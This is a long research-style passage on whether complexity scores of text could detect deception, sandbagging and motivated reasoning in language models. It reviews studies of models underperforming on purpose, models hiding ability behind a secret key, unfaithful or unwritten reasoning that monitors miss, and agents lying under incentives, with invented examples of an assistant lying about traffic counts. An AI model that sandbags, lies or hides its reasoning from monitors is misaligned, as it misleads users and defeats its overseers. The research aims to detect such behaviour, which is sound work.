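No one seems to have measured how complex the ordinary answers of current assistants are, or how often those answers present two sides. In the detective game, even the truthful copy of GPT-4.1 hedged in about one answer in six. Because the two copies gave about the same number of answers, more than a third of all the hedged answers came from the truthful copy. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may hedge more often or less often.

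A true answer can score low and a lie can score high. Suppose a city has tried out its driving fee, an assistant has the traffic counts, and they show no change at all. A council member asks whether the fee worked. An honest assistant might reply:

> No. There were as many cars in the centre during the trial as before it. The fee was a failure.

This answer is clear and correct, and it would score 1. A dishonest assistant might reply:

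> Yes. With fewer cars, buses ran faster, which matters to people who can't afford to drive. But shops also got less passing trade, and shopkeepers are right to worry about that. A higher fee would help the buses more but also hurt the shops more, so the council has to decide how much trade it is willing to lose.

This answer would probably score 5 because it recognises two legitimate interests and explains how they conflict, but the fall in traffic it describes never happened. The trade-off makes the lie more convincing, since a reader weighing buses against shops may not think to check the traffic counts.

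The house style can also create a difference between honest and deceptive answers that has nothing to do with deception. Suppose researchers ask a model what it thinks of the fee and get balanced answers with an average dialectical score of 3. They then tell it to pretend to be a passionate supporter, and the average drops to 1. Open role-play might lower the average just as much. If so, the drop would only measure the difference between answering as an assistant and answering as an advocate.

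The effect could be bigger in models than in people. People in the accountability experiment by Tetlock and colleagues already scored near the bottom of the scale, so their scores had little room to drop. The scores of a model that normally gives balanced answers could drop much further. A study would therefore need at least three kinds of answer from the same model: honest advocacy, open role-play and deceptive advocacy. The honest advocacy would have to be on questions where the model consistently favours one side without being pushed. If the deceptive answers still differed from both of the others, that would be much better evidence of a link with lying.

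### Failing a test on purpose

Many capability tests are multiple choice, so a model that sandbags may lie with a single letter. Integrative complexity can't help detect this, because an answer such as "C" contains no perspectives, no connections and usually no explanation. Researchers have instead borrowed a method that clinical psychologists use to check whether a patient is faking a memory problem.

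Suppose a patient looks at 50 pictures, then sees each one again next to a new picture and has to say which is the old one. Someone with no memory of the pictures would guess and get about 25 right. Guessing would produce 15 or fewer correct answers only about once in 300 attempts, so a patient who scores that low very probably recognises the pictures and is deliberately choosing the wrong ones. Most people who fake memory loss don't score this low, so the test misses many of them, but it seldom classifies an honest patient as faking.

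*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried this on three small models, using ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each subject had 500 questions, so guessing would give about 50 correct answers, and would give 30 or fewer about once in a thousand attempts. Each model answered every question under four sets of instructions, for 24,000 answers in total. One set told the model to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model.

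None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below chance under that instruction, and the lowest score was 15.6 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 mostly kept giving the same answers. Meta's Llama 3 did get worse, falling for example from 49.2 to 30.0 per cent in economics, but mainly because it chose options E and F far too often. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by about 33 percentage points.

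The models could avoid correct answers when the instruction was more specific. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4 per cent and Phi's lowest scores to 3.0 per cent, both far below chance. They apparently didn't take "underperform" to mean "find the right answer and avoid it". A larger model might, but it would also have good reason to stay well above chance, since a weak model would score between chance and full marks. A score below chance is strong evidence that a model has information about the right answers, but scoring above chance is not evidence that it answered in good faith.

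In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the answer options to test whether Llama preferred certain positions or certain content. Llama chose E for 51.2 per cent of questions before the rotation and 49.9 per cent after it, although the text at E had changed every time. With the rotated options, it scored 72.1 per cent when the right answer was at E and 4.3 per cent when it was at A. On individual questions, it kept the same letter after rotation only 37.3 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent threshold Cacioli had set in advance for proving a fixed preference for positions. The overall pattern of letters was still a clear sign of underperformance, but only one model produced it, and a model that chose its wrong answers more carefully would not show this pattern.

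### What auditors found in five models

Some tests require a worked answer, which leaves more text to read. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) split into two teams. One team trained five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the input contained a secret key. The key let this team prove that the ability was still there. The second team had to work out which models were sandbagging without the key. The first team had also done its best to disguise the sandbagging models and to make the other three look as if they were sandbagging.

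The auditors first spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying out prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and missed a sandbagger called Cedar, which they recommended as the only model fit for release.

They had read transcripts by hand and with automated tools, looking for mistakes that seemed deliberate. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. In one question it had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones and four chairs. With the key, it correctly answered 11. Without the key, it numbered the items, gave the trombones a single number, gave the chairs one too despite saying it was ignoring them, and answered 8. A complexity coder would have nothing to score in either answer, because both only describe a count.

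The honest models caused as much trouble. One of them, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the auditors already trusted, padded to look larger. The auditors grew suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed, because they expected more of a large model. The small model had similar weaknesses. Auditors who overestimate how well a model can write could misread low complexity scores in the same way. An automated reader flagged another honest model, Baobab, as suspicious for getting almost exactly half the questions right. The transcripts helped a little with Oak, the second sandbagger, which kept making failed tool calls in hacking challenges, though an honest model made some too.

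Activation probes did better. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity instead of its text. The auditors trained theirs to distinguish a model's activity when it was told to be honest from its activity when it was told to be dishonest. On Cedar, the probes gave raised deception scores across many tests, and the scores were higher without the key than with it. The auditors didn't trust this result enough to act on it, partly because harmless stylistic habits also set off the probes in other models. The probes didn't work on Oak.

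In the second phase, the auditors could retrain the models. They trained a model repeatedly on one correct worked answer from a test and checked whether it did better on the rest. Cedar improved so much that they correctly identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one of the honest models, but switched from a correct verdict on Oak to a wrong one, so they finished with two right out of five. They had run out of time to retrain Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

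Retraining is better at undoing sandbagging than at proving it, because it restored the hidden ability in both sandbaggers but also improved some honest models. The auditors mistook a 10-point gain on a difficult science test by Baobab, an honest model, for a sign of sandbagging. Oak, one of the sandbaggers, gained much more than the 13 points that its secret key unlocked, so some of its gain was ordinary learning.

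All the tests in the game had clear right answers. Integrative complexity would be more useful if a model underperformed on an open-ended task, such as an analysis of a proposed law. A sandbagging model would probably mention fewer considerations and connect them less well, which would lower both subtypes. But a model that couldn't do any better would produce the same simple analysis. Auditors could retrain the model on one excellent analysis, then score its analyses of unrelated laws. If the average score rose from 2 to 5, the model probably already had the ability. It might not have been hiding that ability, though, since an honest model may write a simple analysis because it doesn't know that anyone wants a complex one.

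## Whether written reasoning shows motivated reasoning

Many of the answers in the previous section were too short to score. The reasoning a model writes before its answer looks more promising because it can run to thousands of words and may show what the model considered. Models also write things there that they leave out of their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced a model's answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. The reverse happened in 0.5 per cent.

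These figures come from a keyword search, so they may overstate how often the models acknowledged the hint's influence. A model could write "the expert says B, but experts can be wrong", then choose B for another stated reason, and still count as having acknowledged the hint. Even so, the reasoning contains information that the answers lack. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperform those that see only a model's actions.

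Written reasoning is less useful to a complexity coder than its length suggests, because much of it is calculation or recalled fact, which coders don't score. On a multiple-choice question, a model may discuss all four options without differentiating. "B can't be right, because B would break the rule" dismisses B, so a chain that eliminated three options this way would still score 1. Questions about what someone should do produce much more text that coders can score.

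### Whether the chain records how the model got its answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer. They usually test this by adding a hint to a question and looking at the cases where the hint changes the answer. If the model never mentions the hint in those cases, its reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on the classification method, as three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

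In earlier research, Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful chains were longer than faithful ones, perhaps because a model that doesn't give the real reason for its answer has to come up with another. But *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. Both findings could be true, since giving a model more room to write may reveal more of its reasoning in general, even if some of its longest chains give false reasons. A long chain is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the stated reasoning is faithful.

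Even a chain that mentions every influence may include a lot of text that played no part in producing the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely a model was to give each answer after every step of its reasoning. Models typically moved from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The remaining steps didn't change the probability of the answer. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent and hardly affected performance.

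How early a model settles on an answer depends on the task. According to *Reasoning Theater* (2026), classifiers trained on two models' internal activity could often identify the final answer to an easier question from the start of the reasoning, long before a program reading the text could. By contrast, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that two small models solving arithmetic word problems formed their answers gradually as they wrote. When researchers stopped the models after the first step, they could give the right answer to fewer than 5 per cent of the problems they eventually solved.

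This is a problem for complexity scoring because the written steps matter most in arithmetic, where a coder has almost nothing to score. Questions that call for judgement give the coder plenty of text, but the model may have an answer before it writes any. Most of these experiments used questions with correct answers, so it is unclear when models settle on an opinion.

A coder could give separate scores to the text written before the model settles on its answer and the text written after. If models resemble the people in the accountability experiments, whose thoughts became simpler once they had taken a position, the later text should score lower. Researchers would also need the same comparison for reasoning chains without a hint, because the end of any chain may consist mostly of checking and repetition.

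### How much newer models leave unwritten

Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this with maths problems, rating their difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, without written working. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take at most 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

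This ability seems to grow as models improve in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links it to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiled more evidence for the link with perplexity.

A model that can solve a 40-minute maths problem without written reasoning can presumably also use a one-line hint without mentioning it. The maths test doesn't show that models usually do this, because it measured what they can do without writing, not what they leave out when they are free to write. Still, the result makes a model's failure to mention a consideration weaker evidence that the consideration played no part.

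### A faithful record of biased reasoning

Motivated reasoning and unfaithfulness are different problems. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) point out that a chain of thought could faithfully record motivated reasoning and still mislead a reader, for example by emphasising the reasons for a desired outcome and downplaying the reasons against it. They found that motivated reasoning increased as they trained models towards behaviour that conflicted with instructions the models were later given.

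In people, strong convictions were associated with lower dialectical and higher elaborative complexity, and one-sided reasoning in a model might show the same pattern. But a model could also reach a predetermined conclusion by presenting both sides fairly and then favoring one in the last sentence, and that sentence would barely affect either score.

### Planting a hint and looking for its influence

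*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested whether motivated reasoning is easier to detect in a model's internal activity than in its text. The study used three small models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, algebra, science and common sense. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with a hint for each option in turn.

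The hints came in three forms. In one, the prompt included a claim that an expert had indicated a particular answer. In another, the conversation already contained an answer that appeared to come from the model, and the user asked the model to explain its reasoning. The third hid the suggested answer in a tag that looked like part of the file's formatting.

Suppose a model chooses A when there is no hint. If it switches to B after a hint for B, Mirtaheri and Belkin label the response "motivated". If it stays with A, the response is "resistant". If the hint is for A and the model still chooses A, the response is "aligned". The models seldom switched to an option that the hint didn't favour.

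The planted earlier answer produced the most motivated responses and the formatting tag the fewest. The models often ignored hints on algebra problems but were much easier to sway on common-sense questions.

These labels depend on a single pair of answers, so a nearly undecided model might have switched after any small change to the prompt. But the model rarely switched to options nobody had suggested, as it would have if small changes were enough. A more serious objection is that following a hint isn't necessarily motivated reasoning. A student who changes an answer after hearing an expert's opinion has learned something relevant, and a model has nothing obvious to gain from choosing B. The cases look like rationalisation because the model argues for B as if it had worked out the answer by itself. To focus on such cases, the researchers removed any response to the expert or formatting hints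 that contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata".

They then trained activation probes to predict the labels. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen motivated response a higher score than a randomly chosen response of another kind. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before a model wrote any reasoning, the probes predicted which responses would be motivated with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. So the model's activations after reading the prompt already contained some information about whether the hint would change its answer, though far from enough to be sure.

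Once the reasoning is complete, resistant responses are easy to recognise because their answer doesn't match the hint. Motivated and aligned responses are harder to tell apart because both end with the suggested answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested how well the probes and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, could distinguish them. GPT-5-nano received the question, hint, full reasoning and answer, and judged whether the responding model would have answered differently without the hint.

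Probes applied before the reasoning detected motivated reasoning about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of it. Probes applied at the end did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. In one case, Qwen switched from A to B after a formatting hint and argued for B without mentioning the hint. GPT-5-nano judged that the hint had made no difference, while the probe scored the response 0.954 for motivated reasoning.

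The researchers also trained probes to identify which option the hint had suggested. For Qwen, on academic questions with an expert hint, the best probe was right 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy then fell almost to the 25 per cent expected from guessing and rose again to 95 per cent near the end. The model may return to the hint just before answering. If so, the middle of a chain could be ordinary weighing of the options and only the end might be one-sided. An average score for the whole chain could hide that change. However, probes could also identify the suggested option when a model went on to reject it, so finding the hint in a model's activity doesn't prove that the hint affected the answer.

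### What the comparison says about reading the text

The probes had a large advantage over the reader, GPT-5-nano. They learned from thousands of labelled examples of the same kind, while GPT-5-nano had only written instructions and is small and old by late-2026 standards. The experiment shows that the models' internal activity contains useful information about motivated reasoning, but a stronger reader, or one trained on labelled chains, might find much more in the text.

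The detectors may also have been recognising wrong answers rather than motive. When a model usually gets a question right without a hint, a hint that agrees with its answer usually points to the correct option, and a hint that changes its answer usually points to a wrong one. A reader able to solve the questions could therefore do well at detection without finding any sign of bias in the reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that models may process correct and misleading hints differently, and they haven't tested the probes outside multiple-choice questions with explicit hints.

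Complexity scores would face the same problem, since arguing for a wrong answer may require different text from arguing for a right one, whatever the motive. A complexity coder would also have less information than GPT-5-nano, which was given the hint and the answer it favoured. But the coder would examine the structure of the argument, which a reader asked about motive might ignore.

No one appears to have published integrative complexity scores for chains labelled this way. The experiment's code is public, so other researchers could regenerate the chains and have coders score them. The algebra problems would be of little use, but reasoning about ethics, law or everyday behaviour might contain enough judgement to score.

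The planted earlier answer puts the model in much the same position as someone who has stated an opinion and must now defend it. If models respond as people do, dialectical complexity should fall more after this hint than after the formatting tag.

### Lying takes more words of reasoning

Cognitive strain is another possible sign of deception in a chain of thought. Morales and colleagues measured the extra reasoning that models wrote when lying by counting reasoning tokens, the words and parts of words that a model generates before its answer. Some companies hide the reasoning text but report its length, so a monitor can use this count even when it can't read the reasoning.

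The researchers gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions about applying rules, matters of fact and what people should do. They instructed each model to play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter", someone who speaks without regard for the truth. Each model answered all the questions many times in each role, starting each question with no memory of the others.

Under the first two instructions, the models answered correctly at least 99.9 per cent of the time as truth-tellers and incorrectly at least 96 per cent of the time as liars. The researchers excluded the exceptions. The table compares the typical length of the models' reasoning in each role with its length in the truthful role.

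| Model | Reasoning when lying | Reasoning when indifferent to truth | Correct answers when indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.1 times as long | 1.1 times as long | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0 times as long | 2.1 times as long | 76.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.1 times as long | 4.0 times as long | 41.2% |

The lengths for Gemma leave out responses with no reasoning. Gemma skipped the reasoning for 28.4 per cent of questions as a truth-teller but only 5.8 per cent as a liar, so the full difference is larger than the table shows. The increase was fairly consistent across types of question, except that Gemma used about the same number of tokens for lies and true answers when reasoning about what is the case.

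Morales and colleagues included the indifferent role as a control. They expected it to need the least reasoning, because a liar has to identify the truth to avoid it, while someone indifferent to the truth can skip that step. Instead, it needed about as much reasoning as lying, or more in Qwen's case.

This result counts against the idea that suppressing the truth causes the extra reasoning. GPT-OSS is the clearest case. In the indifferent role, it wrote twice as much as in the truthful role but gave the correct answer about three quarters of the time, so avoiding the right answer can't explain all the extra tokens.

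The control also had problems. Its prompt told models to think carefully while playing someone who doesn't care what is true, and some of their reasoning was about how to reconcile the two instructions. They also reasoned about what a liar or a "bullshitter" would do, and some wondered whether the role was a test of their safety training. Longer reasoning could therefore come from the effort of playing an unfamiliar role rather than from dishonesty.

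Choosing a lie can also take extra steps, because a question with four options has three false answers to choose from and only one true one. In some of their reasoning, the models compared the false options, and Qwen at one point considered which would sound most plausible. That comes closer to an intention to deceive than picking a wrong letter does.

A better control would be an honest task that is as awkward as lying. Researchers could tell a model to find the correct option and give the next letter, answering B when A is correct. As in lying, the model would have to find the right answer and avoid stating it, but the person who set the rule would know what the answer meant. If lying still took more tokens, the difference would be harder to attribute to unusual instructions. Using questions with only two options would leave the model only one possible lie.

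All the lies in the main experiment were role-play. Morales and colleagues mention another analysis in which models wrote longer reasoning when they misrepresented their own actions without being told to. This makes it less likely that role-play alone explains the effect, but models may misrepresent their actions more often on difficult tasks, which need more reasoning anyway.

### Cognitive load is only half an analogy

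People tend to take longer to respond when they lie, and other research has found that models write more reasoning on the problems that take people longer. The number of tokens in a model's reasoning is therefore a reasonable counterpart to human response time.

But the cognitive strain model also depends on a shortage of mental resources. Extra tokens don't cause such a shortage, because they give a language model more computation and a written record it can refer back to.

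Morales and colleagues set no limit on the length of reasoning for the two models they ran themselves. If researchers capped it at, say, 200 tokens, a model might use most of them to construct a lie and have few left for weighing perspectives. The strain model would then predict that complexity drops more for lies than for honest answers, and that the drop shrinks as the cap rises.

Longer reasoning isn't necessarily more complex. In a typical lie from the experiment, GPT-OSS wrote that D was correct and that a liar couldn't choose it, then listed the three false options and picked one. These steps add tokens, but none of them recognises a second legitimate perspective. A human coder would give the passage a 1 or refuse to score it, and ten more lines of checking wouldn't change that. Text length can skew automatic scores, so a program might still give the longer reasoning of a lie a higher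 complexity score.

### Two chains of thought, scored

Here is an invented example of how complexity scores could point the wrong way. An assistant has to decide whether a city should spend the income from its driving fee on night buses (A) or cycle lanes (B). Without a hint, it chooses A. With a formatting tag that marks B as correct, it writes:

> Night buses would get nurses and cleaners home safely, and these workers have waited years for them. Cycle lanes would help more people and make the school run safer, which matters just as much. Every pound spent on one makes the other group wait longer. But lanes cost little once they are built, so building them first would free up money for buses sooner. The answer is B.

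In a separate conversation, with no hint, the assistant has to work out how much the fee brings in over a working week:

> This is clearly a multiplication problem. The fee is £6 and 4,000 drivers pay it each day, so the daily income is £24,000. Over five days that comes to £120,000. The answer is £120,000.

The reasoning about buses and lanes would probably score 5 overall, with 5 for dialectical complexity and 1 for elaborative complexity. It recognises two legitimate needs, explains how they conflict and proposes an order of spending that takes both into account. The calculation would score 1 on all three measures, though some coders would refuse to score it because only its first sentence contains a judgement. So the rationalisation would get the higher score, although the calculation is honest and correct.

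Anyone who treated low complexity as a sign of motivated reasoning would suspect the calculation but not the rationalisation. It is unfair to compare a policy question with arithmetic, but a monitor that scored everything a model wrote would do so.

Sticking to one question doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the assistant had ended its reasoning about buses and lanes like this:

> But buses could start next month, while lanes would take two years to build, so starting with buses would help people sooner. The answer is A.

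This version would also score 5. The hint may have affected only the last two sentences, and a complexity score doesn't measure which side they favour. A researcher would have to rerun the question without the hint to detect its influence, and the change of answer would show it without any scoring.

### What would count in favour of the measure

The best evidence for the measure would be one-sided elaboration that appears only when researchers have planted a preference. They could ask a model the same policy question many times, sometimes with no planted preference and sometimes with one for each side. They might tell it that its developer makes cycle-lane paint or runs a bus company. Using questions without a correct answer would keep the wrong-answer problem out of the results. Coders would score reasoning chains of similar length without knowing which preference, if any, the model had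 been given.

Suppose the neutral chains average 3 for dialectical complexity and 2 for elaborative complexity. If the chains with a planted preference averaged 1.5 and 3.5, whichever side the preference favoured, that would be good evidence that the preference had changed the structure of the reasoning. A shift for only one side would be weaker evidence, because one policy may be easier to defend at length.

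The researchers would also need to test an irrelevant addition to the prompt, such as the name of the city's mayor, to check whether extra information alone has the same effect. They would need open advocacy as a comparison, as in a study of lies.

If complexity shifted only when the planted preference changed the answer, the scores could help to identify changed answers. If it also shifted in the aligned cases, where the model would have given the same answer anyway, the scores could still be detecting motivated reasoning. A person can reason in a biased way towards a conclusion they would have reached fairly, and the same may be true of a model. Labels based only on changed answers would count such detections as false alarms.

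Even then, the measure would be worth using only if it added something to existing methods. Researchers could test this on reasoning chains where a capable reader found no sign of bias but the answer changed with the planted preference. If complexity scores separated those chains from neutral ones on new questions and with new kinds of preference, they would be detecting something the reader missed.

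## From a group difference to a verdict on one answer

In Candussio and colleagues' detective game, the culprit hedged nearly twice as often as the truthful copy. With 2,269 answers, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But flagging every hedged answer as deceptive would miss 70 per cent of the culprit's answers and wrongly flag one in six of the truthful copy's. If only 1 answer in 100 came from the culprit, about 98 in 100 flags would be wrong.

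Integrative complexity could easily fail in the same way. Lying might reliably change a model's average score, but the scores of individual lies and honest answers could overlap so much that a single score would be weak evidence of whether an answer is a lie.

### How much two groups overlap

The standardised difference, *d*, expresses the gap between two averages in units of how much individual scores vary:

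*d* = (average for lies − average for honest answers) / standard deviation

Suppose a coder subtracts each answer's dialectical score from its elaborative score. If the result averages 0 for honest answers and 1.2 for lies, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.5, then *d* is 0.8.

No one has measured *d* for the complexity of a language model's lies, so the calculations below use an illustrative value of 0.8. Psychologists usually call that a large effect, and it may well be too high, since the verbal cues that Velutharambath and colleagues tested on human lies probably had effects below 0.3.

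If the scores in both groups follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same standard deviation, then

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The √2 appears because AUC compares one random lie with one random honest answer, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. With a *d* of 0.8, AUC is Φ(0.57), or about 0.71.

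That figure assumes a trained human coder. A program adds errors, which spread the scores out and shrink the standardised difference, *d*. If the program's scores correlate with human scores at *r*, and its errors are unrelated to lying, *d* falls to about *r* × *d*. AutoIC's correlation of .46 for single paragraphs would reduce *d* from 0.8 to about 0.37 and AUC to 0.60. Its correlation of .82 for whole documents would give a *d* of about 0.66 and an AUC of 0.68.

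These figures are rough. Complexity scores are whole numbers that bunch near the bottom of the scale, so they don't follow a normal distribution. AutoIC's correlations come from overall scores of human writing, and the program may be worse at tracking the gap between the two subtypes in a model's answers. Its errors may also be related to lying, for example if a model used more empty contrast phrases when it lied.

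### Why most flags would be wrong

AUC doesn't depend on how common lies are, but the share of flags that are correct does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, and the threshold is set so that 5 per cent of honest answers are flagged. With a *d* of 0.8, the detector catches about 20 of the lies. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest answers, so only about 4 per cent of its 515 flags are correct.

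The table repeats the calculation for AutoIC, and for a model that lies in a quarter of its answers. The false-alarm rate is 5 per cent throughout.

| Scoring method | *d* | AUC | Lies caught | Flags that are right if 1 answer in 100 is a lie | Flags that are right if 1 in 4 is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained coder | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20% | 4% | 57% |
| AutoIC, whole documents | 0.66 | 0.68 | 16% | 3% | 52% |
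| AutoIC, single paragraphs | 0.37 | 0.60 | 10% | 2% | 40% |

A stricter threshold hardly helps. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the trained coder's scores would catch only 6 per cent of lies, and if 1 answer in 100 were a lie, 94 per cent of the flags would still be wrong. Many detection experiments use equal numbers of lies and honest answers. On such a test, 80 per cent of the flags from the first detector in the table would be right, compared with 4 per cent if 1 answer in 100 were a lie.

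Both base rates in the table are realistic for some models. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or tidying an inbox, and added pressure, for example a broken tool or an order from a supposed authority. A judge model compared each final report with the record of what happened. Among the runs it could decide, it found deception in 24.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and none of 472 for Claude Opus 5, so any flag on Claude Opus 5 would have been a false alarm. The researchers designed these tasks to tempt the models, so deception is probably rarer in ordinary use.

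A weak detector could still serve as a first filter. In the example with 10,000 answers, checking the 515 flagged ones would uncover about 20 lies, while checking 515 at random would uncover about 5. That might be worthwhile if each check took a minute, but the detector would miss the other 80 or so lies.

### Averaging many answers

Averages contain less noise than single scores. If a model's answers are either all lies or all honest, and their scores vary independently, averaging *n* answers multiplies *d* by √*n*. With 25 answers, AutoIC's paragraph-level *d* would rise from 0.37 to about 1.8 and its AUC from 0.60 to 0.90.

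Models seldom lie in every answer, though. If 1 answer in 100 is a lie, the average moves by only a hundredth of the full difference, which is 0.008 standard deviations for a trained coder. To raise *d* to 2, for an AUC of about 0.92, the coder would have to score 62,500 answers, which would take more than 2,000 hours at two minutes each. AutoIC would need nearly 300,000 answers. Even then, the average would only suggest that the model sometimes lies, without identifying the lies. The deception scores that Wu and colleagues calculated from thousands of puzzles also describe a model's tendency rather than any particular answer.

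Tiny shifts caused by lies are also easy to confuse with shifts that have other causes. If users started asking about more contested subjects and this raised the average honest score by 0.05 standard deviations, the change would be six times as large as the effect of the lies. Collecting more answers would measure the shift more precisely but wouldn't show what caused it.

House style causes a similar problem when researchers compare models. Suppose a fifth of the variation in honest scores comes from lasting differences between models. All 25 answers from one model then share an error that averaging can't remove. With 25 answers, AutoIC's AUC would be only 0.71 instead of 0.90, and more answers could not raise it above 0.72.

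Comparing a model with itself controls for its house style but not for other differences between the honest and deceptive conditions. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found this problem in activation probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had models give true answers as ordinary assistants and false ones as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the existing probes they tested had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. But only the characters gave false answers, so the instructions alone were enough to identify which answers were false.

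The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same character's instructions. One probe dropped from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44, so both tended to rate true answers as more dishonest than false ones. Further tests suggested that many of the probes were detecting whether an answer followed instructions, or how likely the model was to give it. A complexity study that compared an ordinary assistant with a model told to deceive could have the same flaw.

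### An experiment that could settle the question

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a benchmark called KnownLieBench, in which each model plays a customer-service agent. The model first answers a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund, and only the cases it gets right count. In one condition, the agent then learns that the company would prefer not to pay, but it is not told to lie. In another, it is instructed to deny the refund and invent a reason. A third condition has no conflicting incentive.

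Across 18 models, agents lied in about a quarter of cases when they had only an incentive to lie, and in about 69 per cent when instructed to. With suspicious customers, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9 to 88 per cent. Instructed lies therefore include many that a model wouldn't otherwise tell, and they may be written differently. A complexity study should focus on the lies that models tell without instruction, when they have only the incentive.

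Most of the lies in KnownLieBench involve made-up company policies, which coders would often treat as plain description, so a complexity study needs questions that call for advice. Suppose a model has the results of the city's driving-fee trial and must advise the council, in about 150 words, on whether to keep the fee. The researchers vary whether the traffic counts show a clear fall or no change. They also vary a private note, in which the model reads either that its operator earns more if the fee stays or that the operator earns the same either way.

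| Private note | Traffic fell | Traffic did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator earns more if the fee stays | Model can honestly support the fee | Model has a reason to lie |
| Operator earns the same either way | Honest baseline | Honest baseline |

Comparing the two cells on the right measures the effect of the incentive alone. It doesn't isolate the effect of lying, because the incentive may also make the model more one-sided. To isolate that effect, the researchers would compare the top two cells, using only answers that support the fee and say traffic fell. The model would have the same incentive and take the same side in both sets of answers, but it would be lying about the counts only in those on the right.

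As a control, the model would also write a group of answers that openly argue for the fee. These would be for a debate in which everyone knew the model had been assigned that side, and it would have to report the counts correctly.

The researchers also need evidence of the model's beliefs from outside the answer. They could ask it in separate conversations, without the private note, whether traffic fell, and keep only cases where it gets the right answer every time. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that this may not be enough. A prompt can change what a model believes, or the model may treat the whole scenario as fiction. When they asked Google models about scenarios from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests honesty under pressure, the newer and larger models mostly didn't find the scenarios plausible.

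Changing the audience would help with the second problem. If the council already has the traffic counts, lying about them is pointless, so a model that lies to mislead the council should mostly stop, while one that is only playing a crooked adviser might continue. Smith and colleagues suggest the same kind of test for a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

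Labeling errors shrink the measured difference between groups. If one label in eight were wrong in each group, a true *d* of 0.8 would be measured as about 0.6. Errors on that scale are plausible. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had a judge model review their candidate lies with full information, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

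Coders would give each answer separate dialectical and elaborative scores without knowing which condition it came from. Before coding began, the researchers would predict, based on the human evidence, that dialectical scores would fall and elaborative scores would rise. They would also match answers for length. According to *LH-Deception* (2025), models that needed longer interactions to finish their tasks deceived more often, though Zhang and colleagues found no consistent link.

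A study would need about 100 answers per group to have a good chance of detecting a *d* of 0.4. With four cells and the open advocacy, that makes 500 answers, which one coder could score in about 17 hours. The answers should cover many topics, because 100 versions of the same advice would contain much less information than 100 independent answers. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would take thousands of honest answers, since a group of 100 would contain only about one false alarm.

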